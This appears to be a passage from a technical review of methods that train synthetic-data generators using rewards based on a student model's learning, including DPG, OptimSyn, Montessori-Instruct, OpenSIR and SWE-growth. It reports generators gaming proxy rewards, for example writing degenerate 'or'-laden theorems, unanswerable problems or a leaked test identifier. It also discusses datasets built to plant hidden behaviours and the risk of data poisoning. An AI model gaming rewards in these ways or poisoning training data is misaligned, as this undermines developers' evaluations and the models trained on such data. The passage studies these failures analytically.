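With a single step of SGD, the metagradient reduces to the dot product of gradients from the previous section. Many methods for estimating influence use this dot product and ignore the optimizer. In Thrush and colleagues' tests, the dot product did much worse than the metagradient through Adam, even with a single step. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, because they tried up to 14 learning rates for SGD on each task and did not tune the learning rate for Adam.

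They don't fully explain the difference, but Adam's formula suggests a reason. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. At the first step there is no history, so a weight whose average gradient over the batch is $g$ changes by about

$$-\eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2+\epsilon}},$$

with $\epsilon = 10^{-9}$ in these experiments. Unless $g$ is very close to zero, the fraction is almost exactly 1 or −1, and one more text pulling the same way changes nothing. If $g$ is close to zero, a single text can decide which way the weight moves. The derivative of the fraction with respect to $g$ is about 31,600 at $g = 0$ and about 1 at $g = 0.001$. Under SGD, the corresponding derivative is the same for every weight.

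This matters for a picture because every square has to be right. A reward computed through SGD can keep rising as texts push harder on weights that already move the right way, whereas a reward computed through Adam comes mostly from weights whose direction is still undecided, where the remaining errors are easiest to fix. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it applies less to later steps, when Adam has built up a history of gradients.

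Two methods that need less compute also take the optimizer into account. Chen and colleagues consider exact metagradients impractical for updating a generator during large-scale training, so they instead calculate the direction in which AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer, would move the student if it trained on one question. The reward is the cosine similarity between that direction and the gradient that would raise the student's accuracy on a labelled set. The length of an answer affects the size of its gradient, and using the cosine keeps this from distorting the reward.

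*Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) selects from existing synthetic examples instead of training a generator. From the same saved state, it takes one AdamW step with the example's gradient and another with a gradient of zero, and treats the difference as the example's effect. Both methods score each example almost as if it were the only one in the batch. They take far less computation than DPG, but they miss interactions between texts, such as when one text determines which way a weight moves because the others together would barely move it.

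### Generators that learn the test content

It is hard to guess what text would draw a picture in GPT-2, so Thrush and colleagues also chose goals for which the useful data is obvious. One goal was a low loss on German, Spanish, French or Italian translations of LAMBADA, a collection of short passages from stories. The articles and the prompt were in English, and the prompt didn't mention translation. The student was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and each reward came from one training step on 1,024 texts.

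After 120 updates, the generators rewarded through Adam wrote in the right language, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. None of the other rewards reliably achieved this, including three that scored the text directly:

- similarity to the LAMBADA passages, measured with embeddings
- edit distance from those passages, which counts the characters one would have to change
- the probability that fastText, a language classifier, assigned to the target language

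To test the data on a larger scale, the researchers trained the model on 10 million tokens from each generator, mixed with some ordinary web text. They measured its perplexity on LAMBADA passages that had not been used to compute the rewards. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the correct text a higher probability.

| Source of training data | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
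| No further training | 134 | 204 | 89 | 129 |
| Untrained generator | 141 | 218 | 97 | 145 |
| DPG through Adam | 64 | 31 | 33 | 43 |
| DPG through SGD | 99 | 54 | 48 | 87 |
| One score per dataset | 132 | 229 | 97 | 138 |
| Embedding similarity | 135 | 207 | 95 | 135 |
| Edit distance | 131 | 213 | 94 | 138 |
| Language classifier | 128 | 368 | 91 | 211 |
| LAMBADA passages themselves | 44 | 18 | 22 | 30 |

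DPG through Adam cut the Spanish perplexity from 204 to 31, although each reward measured the effect of only one training step. The same data also cut the Spanish perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B without instruction tuning, a related model that was not used to compute the rewards, from 163 to 20.

The SGD row is less of a failure than Thrush and colleagues suggest. They write in their introduction that data from SGD-rewarded generators did not make the student do well, even when the student trained with Adam. But in this test, the SGD data lowered perplexity in all four languages under Adam-style training, even though the texts were not in the right language. Among the generated datasets, it came second only to DPG through Adam. The simple dot product conveyed a good deal of useful information, at least for these goals.

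The language classifier is an example of a proxy reward that stops tracking improvement. The Spanish generator it rewarded ended up repeating a phrase about "el año" (the year). The student trained on this data did far worse on real Spanish than it had before the training.

The rewarded texts changed in content as well as language. In the samples for an article about an Armenian politician, the Spanish generator first turned the politician into a character in English story dialogue, then later switched to Spanish. By the final update, it was writing a Spanish story that left him out entirely. LAMBADA consists of stories, so both changes lower the loss. The prompt had asked the generator to "keep the meaning and every content of the article intact," but the reward didn't measure this. The training also lacked the penalty that developers often include for drifting away from the original model.

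In the last experiment, the metric was the student's loss on one random 32-character identifier. The identifier was effectively impossible to guess and appeared nowhere in the prompt or the untrained generator's output. After up to 360 updates of 1,024 texts each, the generator wrote the identifier when given ordinary Wikipedia articles. With SGD or a shared dataset score, the generator never learned any part of it.

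After 109 updates, the generator wrote zeros separated by hyphens, in roughly the format of the identifier. After 159, it wrote strings with most of the right characters. Training on any string in this format probably makes the target slightly more likely, so the reward could have led the generator from the format to fragments and then to the whole identifier.

Once the generator had the identifier, it filled the rest of the text with solutions to unrelated maths problems. DPG gives each text its own reward, but all the tokens within a text share that reward. The reward for the identifier therefore also reinforced whatever came after it.

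These two cases affect how developers should guard against copying. Hiding the test problems from the generator, as Sundaram and colleagues do, is a sensible precaution when each dataset receives one noisy score. But a detailed reward for each text can convey test content to a generator that has never been shown the test, so a developer who uses DPG would have to search the generated data for test content or evaluate the student on a separate test. Thrush and colleagues used a separate test for the four languages, so the improvement there can't come only from memorised passages. The identifier had no separate test because the goal was to reproduce it.

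### Effects that a reader can't see

The texts behind the picture of 67 look different. In the samples for an article about a German rally co-driver, the final text is still a recognisable rephrasing of the article. Earlier ones contain a few strange words, an invented job as a firefighter and a reply claiming that the user had not supplied an article. A careful reader would find these mistakes, but models of this size often make them, and nothing in the text hints at a picture.

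The number of texts helps explain this. The picture has 42 squares and the student trains on 98,304 texts, or about 2,300 per square. Even the QR code allows more than 200 per square. Each text needs to shift the weights only slightly in the right direction, and small differences in word choice or punctuation can do that. The first entries in GPT-2's vocabulary are punctuation marks and symbols, so the patch in the corner may depend on something as minor as where the rephrasings use quotation marks.

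Whether rewarded data stays readable depends on the goal. The generator rewarded for lowering the norm of GPT-2's output matrix soon wrote strings of unrelated words, broken code and foreign characters. A broad goal may favor text that a human reader would also prefer. Calian and colleagues used the loss on a wide range of text as their metric, and their scorer gave low weights to wrongly encoded characters, scanning errors and irrelevant content.

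The only evidence that the picture texts look ordinary is a few samples, and nobody asked readers to tell them from normal rephrasings. A larger study, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), used DPG and three other methods to produce datasets that look like normal training data but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated way. For example, the model may answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Machine learning researchers read samples from 64 of these datasets and guessed which of eight behaviours each would cause.

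The researchers named a behaviour that the dataset did cause in 63% of 168 trials. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. The margin of error is about seven points if the trials are treated as independent, so the researchers probably did better than chance, but not by much. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier OpenAI model, was right in 86% of trials. That figure overstates its skill somewhat, because it often gave an answer that was correct for two thirds of the datasets. The model named the behaviour that the dataset was built to cause in 57% of trials, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for chance.

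Ye and colleagues also trained five other models on the datasets. Of the datasets whose effect automated readers had correctly predicted, 84% caused the behaviour in all five models, compared with 53% of those whose effect none of the readers had predicted. The effects that are hardest to see in the text thus seem to depend more on which model is trained, as one would expect if they come from small statistical patterns rather than from what the text says.

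Reading the data can catch gibberish, false statements, the wrong language or a copied test answer, but it can't show that the data has no other effect. Training a student on the data and testing it gives better evidence, but only about the effects that someone thinks to test for, and few people would check a weight matrix for a QR code. Thrush and colleagues warn that attackers could use this kind of control for data poisoning, planting training text that gives a model hidden biases or behaviours.

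### Metrics without labels

DPG's differentiable metric doesn't require labelled pairs. The language experiments used 2,320 passages of plain text for each language, with no questions or reference answers. The identifier metric needed only the string itself, and the norm metric needed no text because it depends only on the weights.

However, training directly on unlabelled text can work better than using it to train a generator. The last row of the perplexity table shows models trained on the LAMBADA passages that had supplied the reward. They did better than DPG in every language, with a Spanish perplexity of 18 against 31, and required no outer loop. If suitable text is available and training on it is allowed, direct training is simpler. A generator is more useful when the goal is a property that no existing text describes, or when the available text is suitable for measuring a student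 but not for training one.

Many goals still require labels. For example, a developer could reward correct answers with either of MASS's differentiable losses, but both need labelled problems. Chen and colleagues take a similar approach, using 800 labelled science questions by default.

Ye and colleagues faced the same difficulty with behaviours that only a judge model can recognise. For each of the 75 to 96 test prompts for a behaviour, they had a model write answers that show the behaviour and neutral answers that don't. Let $y^+$ be an answer of the first kind and $y^-$ one of the second. Their metric is the average difference

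$$\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \log p_\theta(y^-\mid x)$$

over the prompts $x$. No person had to label anything, but the reference answers act as labels, and a judge model had to check them. The metric is also only a proxy for the behaviour, because a student can find the reference answers more probable without writing anything like them itself. Ye and colleagues saw signs of over-optimisation after about 100 generator updates, so they stopped there and chose the checkpoint whose data produced the behaviour most strongly.

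DPG also requires access to the student's weights and gradients throughout training. SEAL's reward requires only the student's answers after training, so it can use any gradable test, including one with no useful derivative. A developer who can reach a model only through a company's fine-tuning service could compute SEAL's reward but not a metagradient. To use DPG, they would have to train the generator against an open model and hope that the data has the same effect on the closed one.

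## Rewarding the rubric that guides data generation

The templates in Cheong and colleagues' experiment were instructions for turning any passage into training text. In *Optimsyn*, a model learns to write separate instructions for each passage. These take the form of a *rubric*, a list of standards that a practice question and its answer should meet. A much larger, frozen teacher model reads the passage and the rubric and writes one question-answer pair. The reward for the rubric is the pair's estimated influence on a student model.

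By default, the rubric writer is Qwen3-8B-Instruct, the teacher is Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which is roughly 30 times larger, and the student is Qwen3-8B-Base. The researchers used 18,665 passages from humanities and social science books and 26,435 medical texts.

### From a passage to a question

One passage is a short section of a book about medieval hospitals. It describes small hospices for pilgrims, large civic hospitals such as Sta Maria Nuova in Florence, and hospitals built by crusading orders. OptimSyn processes it like this:

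1. The rubric writer reads the passage. Its prompt tells it to pick a question type at random, such as short answer or multiple choice, and to decide which qualities matter most for this passage.
2. It writes standards under four headings: the question, the answer, the fit between the two, and technical suitability for training. One published rubric asks for questions that draw on the whole passage and distinguish civic hospitals from small hospices.
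3. A program inserts these standards into a fixed template, which also tells the teacher to write exactly one pair and never to mention the passage.
4. The teacher writes the pair. One published question asks for a comparison of civic hospitals and small hospices by religious background, medical staff and "drivers of expansion".
5. A program checks the pair and estimates its influence. GRPO then compares the rewards of five rubrics written for the same passage.

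### The two branches of the reward

For a question $Q$ and answer $A$, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \mathrm{IF}(Q,A) & \text{if the pair passes every check,}\\ -\lambda & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\mathrm{IF}$ is the estimated influence and $\lambda = 0.1$. The checks cover formatting, non-triviality and safety. Before using the influence scores, the researchers rescale them so that the lowest in the batch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

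Suppose that the raw scores in a batch run from −0.02 to 0.08. A raw score of 0.06 then becomes $(0.06+0.02)/0.10 = 0.8$. Five rubrics for the hospital passage might lead to these rewards:

| Rubric | Passes the checks | Raw influence | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.06 | 0.8 | 1.52 |
| B | Yes | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| C | Yes | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0 |
| D | Yes | −0.02 | 0 | −0.91 |
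| E | No | – | −0.1 | −1.22 |

The rescaling guarantees that rubric D earns more than E, even though D led to a pair that probably harms the student. With raw scores, a valid pair with an influence of −0.15 would earn less than a broken one, so the rubric writer could raise its reward by making the teacher fail.

The penalty provides no training signal when all five pairs fail, because the rewards are then equal. If one pair fails and the other four have equal influence, the failed pair gets an advantage of −2 and the others get 0.5, whatever the value of $\lambda$. In that case, GRPO trains the rubric writer only to pass the checks.

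### What the checks miss

The reward needs checks because any text can get a high influence score by luck, even an unfinished answer or a question that contains its own solution. Thrush and colleagues' generators had no such checks, and the one rewarded for a smaller weight norm ended up writing broken code.

Formatting, non-triviality and safety checks can't establish that an answer is true. According to the published answer about hospitals, municipal funding supported the civic hospitals, and donations from religious orders or parishes drove the growth of the small hospices. The passage contains nothing about how either kind was funded. These claims may be correct, since the teacher model can draw on a lot of history from its training, but the question-answer pair would pass even if they were false. The rubric may have led to these claims, because it suggests questions about what drove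 expansion, and the passage has little on that beyond the Crusades and the religious orders. Each check also covers only one pair at a time, so a thousand nearly identical questions could all pass.

A high influence score doesn't fill this gap. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then tested whether influence estimates could find those sentences. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. A medical pair could likewise score well because it resembles the test questions in form.

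*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) adds separate rewards for quality and for faithfulness to the source text:

$$r = \lambda_q\, r_{\text{quality}} + \lambda_f\, r_{\text{faithful}} + \lambda_i\, r_{\text{influence}}.$$

A faithfulness score could penalise the unsupported claims about funding. But if that score is simply added to the influence reward, enough influence can make up for an unfaithful answer. In OptimSyn, a pair that fails one of the checks loses its whole influence reward, so a developer could make faithfulness a pass-or-fail check of the same kind.

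### How the influence estimate uses the optimizer and the labels

The estimate comes from LESS, a method for selecting training data. For a synthetic pair $z$ and a validation example $z'$, it is

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \bar\eta_i \,\cos\!\big(\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the student after epoch $i$ and $\bar\eta_i$ is that epoch's average learning rate. The vector $\Gamma$ is the direction in which Adam would move the weights after seeing $z$. In MASS's dot product, the pair's plain gradient takes its place. The cosine serves the same purpose as in INFUSER.

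Adam's direction depends on past gradients, so before computing it, the researchers fine-tune the student for one epoch on 10% of the data from the untrained rubric writer. If they use only the checkpoint from the end of that epoch, the sum has a single term, and the rescaling removes the learning rate. The reward is then a rescaled cosine, measured on a student near the start of its training. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes research in which such early scores gradually lost their correlation with the actual fall in loss.

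The validation examples supply the labelled data. For the humanities, they come from the development split of the history questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. For medicine, they are the 1,273 questions in the official test split of MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. MedQA is also one of the six medical benchmarks on which the researchers report results.

They defend this choice on the grounds that the student never trains on the validation questions, but the reward still favours data that helps the student answer them. Copying seems unlikely because the teacher never sees the questions, but the MedQA score still isn't a clean test. The reported overlap checks are confusing because they found no exact matches between the validation set and the MedQA benchmark, whereas all 1,273 questions should have matched if the two sets were the same.

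### Whether estimated influence predicted real gains

The researchers tested the estimate by drawing random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 synthetic pairs and training a student on each. Students trained on subsets with higher average influence were more accurate. A quadratic curve explained 57% of the variation in accuracy for the smaller subsets and 54% for the larger ones. This is a good fit for a score that doesn't require a training run for each candidate, although fitting and evaluating the curve on the same points makes the fit look somewhat better than it is. The curve also flattened at the highest influence values, and reinforcement learning pushes the data toward those values.

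Independent tests of LESS show a similar pattern. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) ranked a pool of existing examples by similarity to a target task, divided it into ten groups and trained a model on 500 examples from each. LESS's ranking predicted loss on the target examples well, unlike two rankings based on the model's internal states or on embeddings. It predicted downstream accuracy less well, particularly for newer models trained on far more text relative to their size. OptimSyn's student is also this kind of model. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings it tested.

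Influence estimates also seem more reliable for sets than for single examples. In *LESSER*, Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) replaced full gradients with output-layer gradients, which take much less compute. The ranking of individual examples changed, but models trained on the selected sets performed about equally well. OptimSyn rewards each pair individually, so it relies on many passages to average out the errors.

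### Scores and ablations

The student trained on OptimSyn's medical data averaged 53.4% over the six benchmarks, compared with 45.3% for the base model. The best of five existing medical datasets gave 51.5%, and the company's instruction-tuned version of the model scored 52.5%. OptimSyn had the highest average because it did consistently well, although some other dataset matched or beat it on every benchmark except one.

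The researchers nevertheless claim decisive wins on HealthBench and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, although another dataset beats OptimSyn on both in their own results. On the medical part of Humanity's Last Exam, OptimSyn gained 0.45 points over the base model. The scores there are all multiples of 1/222, so the gain would be one more correct answer.

In the humanities, training on OptimSyn's data raised the base model's accuracy on the MMLU-Pro history questions from 22.8% to 57.0%. Every other dataset also raised that score, so much of the gain probably comes from teaching the base model to answer in the expected format. OptimSyn's 4.2-point lead over the best of the other datasets, which reached 52.8%, is more relevant, though OptimSyn's reward used questions from the same test.

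In another comparison, the researchers kept the pipeline and changed the reward. The table gives the average over the six medical benchmarks.

| Reward for the rubric writer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Similarity to educational web text | 47.8% |
| A language model's quality comparisons | 48.5% |
| Several quality ratings combined | 50.1% |
| Influence on 100 random validation questions | 46.7% |
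| Influence on 100 questions chosen to cover many skills | 50.5% |
| Influence on 500 random validation questions | 50.1% |
| Influence on 800 random validation questions | 53.3% |
| Influence on all 1,273 validation questions | 53.4% |

With the full validation set, influence beats the best quality score by 3.3 points, or 2.7 if we leave out MedQA. With 100 random questions, influence does worse than all three quality scores, and with 500 it matches the best. So a developer with few labels would do better to choose the validation questions carefully or to reward quality instead. Most of these results come from single runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

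The results tables don't include the untrained rubric writer with the same teacher and number of pairs. In SEAL, that comparison showed that about half of the improvement came before any reinforcement learning. The same could be true here, especially with such a capable teacher.

The researchers processed about 20,000 samples in ten hours on eight H200 GPUs. That is about 14 GPU-seconds per sample, compared with nearly a GPU-minute for one student run in SEAL on slightly older hardware.

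### What the learned rubrics asked for

Before training, the rubrics used general words such as "focus", "align" and "short". Afterwards, terms such as "clarity", "completeness", "parsability", "information density" and "logical soundness" became common. The researchers also found the trained rubrics more varied and more closely tied to their passages.

All five terms appear in the rubric writer's prompt as examples of qualities it might consider. Reinforcement learning may mainly have taught the model to use more of that list, rather than to discover what makes training data useful. The closer attention to each passage is more interesting, because a list of general qualities can't produce it.

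### Montessori-Instruct

Two years earlier, Li, Yu and Xiong (2024), in *Montessori-Instruct*, had trained the teacher itself. Their teacher, Llama3-8B-Instruct, writes instructions such as "write a script about recycling" and then a response to each. To measure the influence of a pair, they train the student on it for one real step and record how far the loss falls on a reference set:

$$I(x,y) = L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta'),$$

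where $\theta'$ is the student after the step. If the loss falls from 1.204 to 1.201, the influence is 0.003. Unlike OptimSyn's cosine, this measures an actual change, and it also reflects how far the pair moves the student. It still covers only one step, and it takes an update and a full evaluation for every pair.

Li and colleagues did this for about 10,000 pairs. They matched instructions with positive influence to ones with negative influence from the same prompt, which gave 6,792 preferences. They trained the teacher on these with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one. This step uses only the sign of the influence, so an instruction that barely helps counts as much as one that helps a lot.

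The trained teacher wrote longer instructions and fewer requests for translations or calculations. One rejected instruction was to explain artificial intelligence in 100 words, while a preferred one was to find the best way to move a package across a city, given traffic, distance and cost. The reference answers came from GPT-4, so the method needed no human labels, but it rewards whatever makes a student better at predicting GPT-4's answers.

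An 8-billion-parameter student trained on the new data won 54.9% of comparisons against one trained on the original teacher's data, and 56.8% after a second round. A student trained on data from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, won 55.0%. Preferences based on influence also worked better than preferences based on GPT-4o's quality ratings (54.9% against 53.4%), though both differences are small enough to be due to chance. A teacher trained on the preferences of a 1.1-billion-parameter student also improved four students with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so a developer could save computation by measuring influence on a small model.

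Li and colleagues also found that the share of upcoming training data with positive influence fell as the student trained. They measured influence again in each round with the updated student, whereas OptimSyn takes its reference gradients from the student after the brief warm-up.

### Rewarding the rubric or the text

A developer can read and change a rubric before the teacher writes anything. For the hospital passage, they could add a rule telling the teacher to state only what the passage supports. They have no comparable way to edit a teacher whose weights have changed. A rubric also works with a model available only through an API, and students improved when the researchers used GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro as the teacher.

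The teacher probably also limits hidden effects, though nobody has tested this. Thrush and colleagues could draw a picture in a student's weights because their generator controlled every word of the training text. A rubric controls the text only through instructions the teacher can interpret, and most instructions that could produce such a picture would look strange to a reader.

The disadvantage is a noisier reward. Suppose pairs generated with rubric A have an average reward of 0.6, pairs generated with rubric B average 0.5, and the teacher's random choices give each pair's reward a standard deviation of 0.2. With one pair from each rubric, A scores higher only about 64% of the time. Averaging four pairs from each raises this to about 76%, but the teacher has to write four times as much. The researchers name this indirect reward as their main limitation. Sampling 10 or 15 rubrics per passage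 instead of five made training steadier and the students more accurate.

A strong teacher can also hide a bad rubric. In one published rubric for the hospital passage, the standards for the answer refer to "game types" and organisational politics, which clearly belong to another book. This may be an editing mistake in the paper. If the model wrote it, a sensible teacher would ignore the irrelevant lines and produce a good pair, and the reward would reinforce the whole rubric, including the mistake. A developer therefore can't tell which lines mattered just by reading the rubric.

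OptimSyn reran Montessori-Instruct with the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen teacher it used for its own method. Over the six medical benchmarks, the student averaged 45.1% with Montessori-Instruct, 48.3% with what appears to be its second round, and 50.2% with OptimSyn. OptimSyn scored higher, but the two methods also use different training algorithms (DPO versus GRPO), and Montessori-Instruct was still improving from one round to the next.

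## Problem generators rewarded by solve rate or student progress

OptimSyn scored a question-answer pair by its estimated effect on a student's weights. For problems the student can attempt, a simpler score is how often the student solves them. In this kind of *self-play*, one model writes problems and another model, or a copy of the same one, learns by solving them. As the student improves, the generator has to write harder problems to keep earning its reward. In principle, the two can keep improving together without human-written problems.

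The usual reward is a proxy, which is high when the student solves a problem sometimes but not always. This follows from how the student learns. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, prove that most existing reinforcement-learning methods learn nothing from questions that a model always fails or always solves. With GRPO, the student needs both successes and failures on the same problem. If it solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ attempts include both is

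$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

With eight attempts, this is 99% for a problem that the student solves half the time and 15% for one that it solves 2% of the time. The proxy therefore measures whether the student can get a training signal from a problem, but not whether that signal helps with any other problem.

### Eight attempts at two problems

Let $s$ be the share of attempts that are correct. A common form of the reward is

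$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0,\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With eight attempts, one success earns the generator 0.875, four earn 0.5, and none or all eight earn nothing.

This formula can reward a flawed problem as highly as a useful one. *OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang and colleagues, 2025) includes two generated problems that show this. One asks for the percentage difference in growth between two interest-bearing accounts after five years, but leaves out the interest rates, so it has no answer. The other asks how many people a company hires in two years if its hiring grows by 10% each quarter. This requires summing a geometric series, and the student often gets the powers wrong, so practice would probably help. The solve rate was one in eight for both. The formula would give each problem 0.875, the highest reward possible with eight attempts, while a sound problem that the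 student solves five times would earn 0.375.

Under these methods, a problem without an answer can have a solve rate above zero. If the generator writes the answer key, the student can match a meaningless key by luck. OpenSIR has no key and treats the student's most common answer as correct, so even if eight attempts give eight different answers, the solve rate is one in eight.

One might expect more attempts to help, but they make the problem worse. The average reward for a problem with true success probability $p$ is $1 - p - (1-p)^n$:

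| True chance of success | Average reward, 8 attempts | Average reward, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| 26% | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Suppose the student matches the answer key of a broken problem one time in 20. With eight attempts, that problem earns the generator about as much reward on average as a sound problem that the student solves 70% of the time. With 32 attempts, it earns two and a half times as much, because at least one lucky match is likely.

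### Valid tasks that give no training signal

In software, a program can reject broken tasks by running tests. In *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a generator plants bugs in real repositories for a student to repair. The method keeps a bug only if it makes the target tests fail and leaves the other designated tests passing, so every remaining task has a real bug to repair.

Most of these tasks were still useless for reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues examined 63 groups of four repair attempts. All four attempts failed in 47 groups and all four succeeded in three, so 50 of the 63 groups (79.4%) gave GRPO no signal. The margin of error is at least ten percentage points, since the bugs came from only 32 source tasks. Some of the 47 groups might have been useful with more attempts, because a student that can repair a bug 10% of the time would fail all four attempts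 66% of the time. A stronger model repaired the bug at least once in four attempts in 17 of the 47 cases, so at least those tasks were solvable.

Liang and colleagues use the stronger model, whose weights stay fixed, to decide which bugs deserve a reward. A valid bug earns 1 in either of two cases:

- The student fails every attempt, but the stronger model succeeds in at least half of its own. The student then trains on the successful repairs.
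- The student has mixed results and the stronger model does better. The student then trains with GRPO.

Other valid bugs receive zero reward. The generator gets a penalty of 1 for a bug that stops the repository from running and a penalty of 0.4 for a patch that breaks the editing rules.

The student, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, improved from 27.7% to 31.7% of issues resolved on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real repository problems. Self-play without the stronger model reached 29.1%. Adding the stronger model's repairs but keeping the older generator reward gave 29.9%. The remaining 1.8 points come from the new reward and a stricter choice of training tasks, whose effects the experiment doesn't separate. Liang and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, but their test covers repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs.

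SWE-growth requires repositories with working tests and access to a better model. A developer with such a model can instead train on its repairs. In the same experiments, this approach scored 30.8%, but it used more than 6,500 tasks, while SWE-growth started from 101.

### Agreement among answers in OpenSIR

OpenSIR requires neither a stronger model nor a program that checks answers. A single model alternates between writing maths problems and solving them, starting from one seed problem, "What is 1+1?" In each round:

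1. The model draws earlier problems from a growing pool and writes several new ones from each. It also has to name up to three mathematical concepts that each new problem requires.
2. It attempts each new problem several times. The most common answer becomes the reference answer, and its share of the attempts becomes the solve rate.
3. A program scores the problems for difficulty, diversity and format.
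4. A method close to GRPO trains the model both to write high-scoring problems and to give the reference answers.
5. All the correctly formatted problems go into the pool.

The difficulty score peaks at a solve rate of 70% and is zero below 50% or above 90%. With eight attempts, it is

$$1 - 4.375\,|s - 0.7| \quad\text{for } 0.5 \le s \le 0.9.$$

Six matching answers earn 0.78, five earn 0.67, seven earn 0.23 and four earn 0.13. The problem that omits the interest rates now earns nothing for difficulty, but the sound problem about hiring also earns nothing. Kwan and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. The student keeps doing badly on geometric series, so the generator gets little reward for writing problems about them.

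The OpenSIR paper justifies the 50% floor with an experiment. When the floor was lowered to 10%, the generator wrote somewhat harder problems, and GPT-5's solve rate fell from 89.8% to 78.3%. But the share of problems on which GPT-5's most common answer matched OpenSIR's reference answer also fell, from 70.8% to 42.3%, as did the student's average score on seven maths benchmarks (see the table).

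| Version of OpenSIR | Maths average | General reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct) | 25.58 | 14.31 |
| Full method | 29.57 | 17.02 |
| Floor lowered to 30% | 27.81 | – |
| Floor lowered to 10% | 25.97 | – |
| No diversity reward | 26.84 | 14.52 |
| Fixed generator | 25.89 | 14.27 |

For comparison, GRPO training on 7,473 human-written problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, reached 28.27 on maths. OpenSIR scored slightly higher without using any of their labels.

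Even with the 50% floor, GPT-5 disagreed with nearly 30% of the reference answers, but human annotators found that 47 of 50 problems from the end of training made sense. If both figures are roughly right, the main fault in the finished generator's data is that the student repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to a reasonable question. A solve-rate target can't detect this because consistent wrong answers produce the same measured solve rate as consistent correct ones.

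With the 70% target, problem difficulty adjusts to the student. During training, the student's solve rate on new problems stayed near 70%. The original model's solve rate on the same problems rose from 48% to 58% by step 80, then fell to 32% by step 200. So the problems became easier at first, as the generator learned to write sensible ones, and then much harder.

### Narrow clusters and the fixed generator

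A solve-rate reward has no term for variety. Once a generator has found a type of problem with the right difficulty, it can write that type repeatedly with different names and numbers. The templates in Cheong and colleagues' experiment became alike in a similar way. OpenSIR counters this with a reward for distance from the pool:

$$\mathrm{score}_{\mathrm{div}}(q) = \min_{q' \in \text{pool}} d(e_q, e_{q'}),$$

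where $e_q$ is the problem's embedding and $d$ is the cosine distance. Using the minimum means that a problem has to differ from every earlier one. If its distances from three problems in the pool are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.04, it earns 0.04, because it nearly repeats the third.

Without this reward, the problems fell into narrow clusters and covered 3,328 distinct concepts instead of 5,914. The maths average lost 2.73 of its 3.99-point gain, and nearly all of the improvement in general reasoning disappeared. This is good evidence that varied problems help more here than another round of well-calibrated but familiar ones. But the reward may only delay the narrowing. In one longer run, the maths average stopped improving after reaching 33.5 at step 300, by which time the problems had become less varied in topic and difficulty.

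The score also includes a bonus for problems with long solutions, which is meant to encourage multi-step reasoning. Like SEAL's reward for longer lists, the bonus could encourage padding.

Kwan and colleagues tested whether the generator needs training by keeping it fixed and training only the student. The average solve rate fell from 72.20% to 64.56%, and its standard deviation rose from 4.49 to 17.37. The maths score was barely higher than the untrained model's. They conclude that a fixed generator can't keep problems at the right difficulty as the student changes.

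The wide variation is more likely to be the main problem than the average, which at 64.56% is still close to the target. The variation means that many problems were too easy or too hard. Invalid problems are another possible cause. Fewer than half of the generator's problems were valid at the start of training, and a fixed generator would have kept writing similar ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of invalid problems. One could test this by training the student only on the fixed generator's valid problems.

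### A quality score in Self-Guided Self-Play

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every step of a proof. The student can't earn a reward for an invalid proof, and any theorem it proves is true. Because this removes the uncertainty about correct answers, the experiment is a useful test of what else can go wrong with a solve-rate reward.

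They start with 3,323 theorems. In each round, the generator reads every theorem that the student hasn't yet proved and writes a simpler, related one. The student attempts all the original and generated theorems eight times each. A generated theorem gets the reward

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}.$$

The difficulty reward $R_{\text{solve}}$ is $1-s$, but it is zero if the student never succeeds or if $s$ is among the highest 30% in the batch. $R_{\text{guide}}$ is a quality score from a third model, the *guide*. All three models start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which was already trained to write Lean proofs.

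Without the guide, the generator learned to write long conclusions made of clauses joined by "or". By the end, more than 80% of its theorems had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the originals, and its conclusions were nearly ten times as long on average. Such a conclusion is true if any one of its clauses is true, so the generator can probably adjust the difficulty by adding clauses until the student only occasionally finds one it can prove. Lean accepts the proof and the solve rate looks ideal, but the student learns little that helps with the original theorem.

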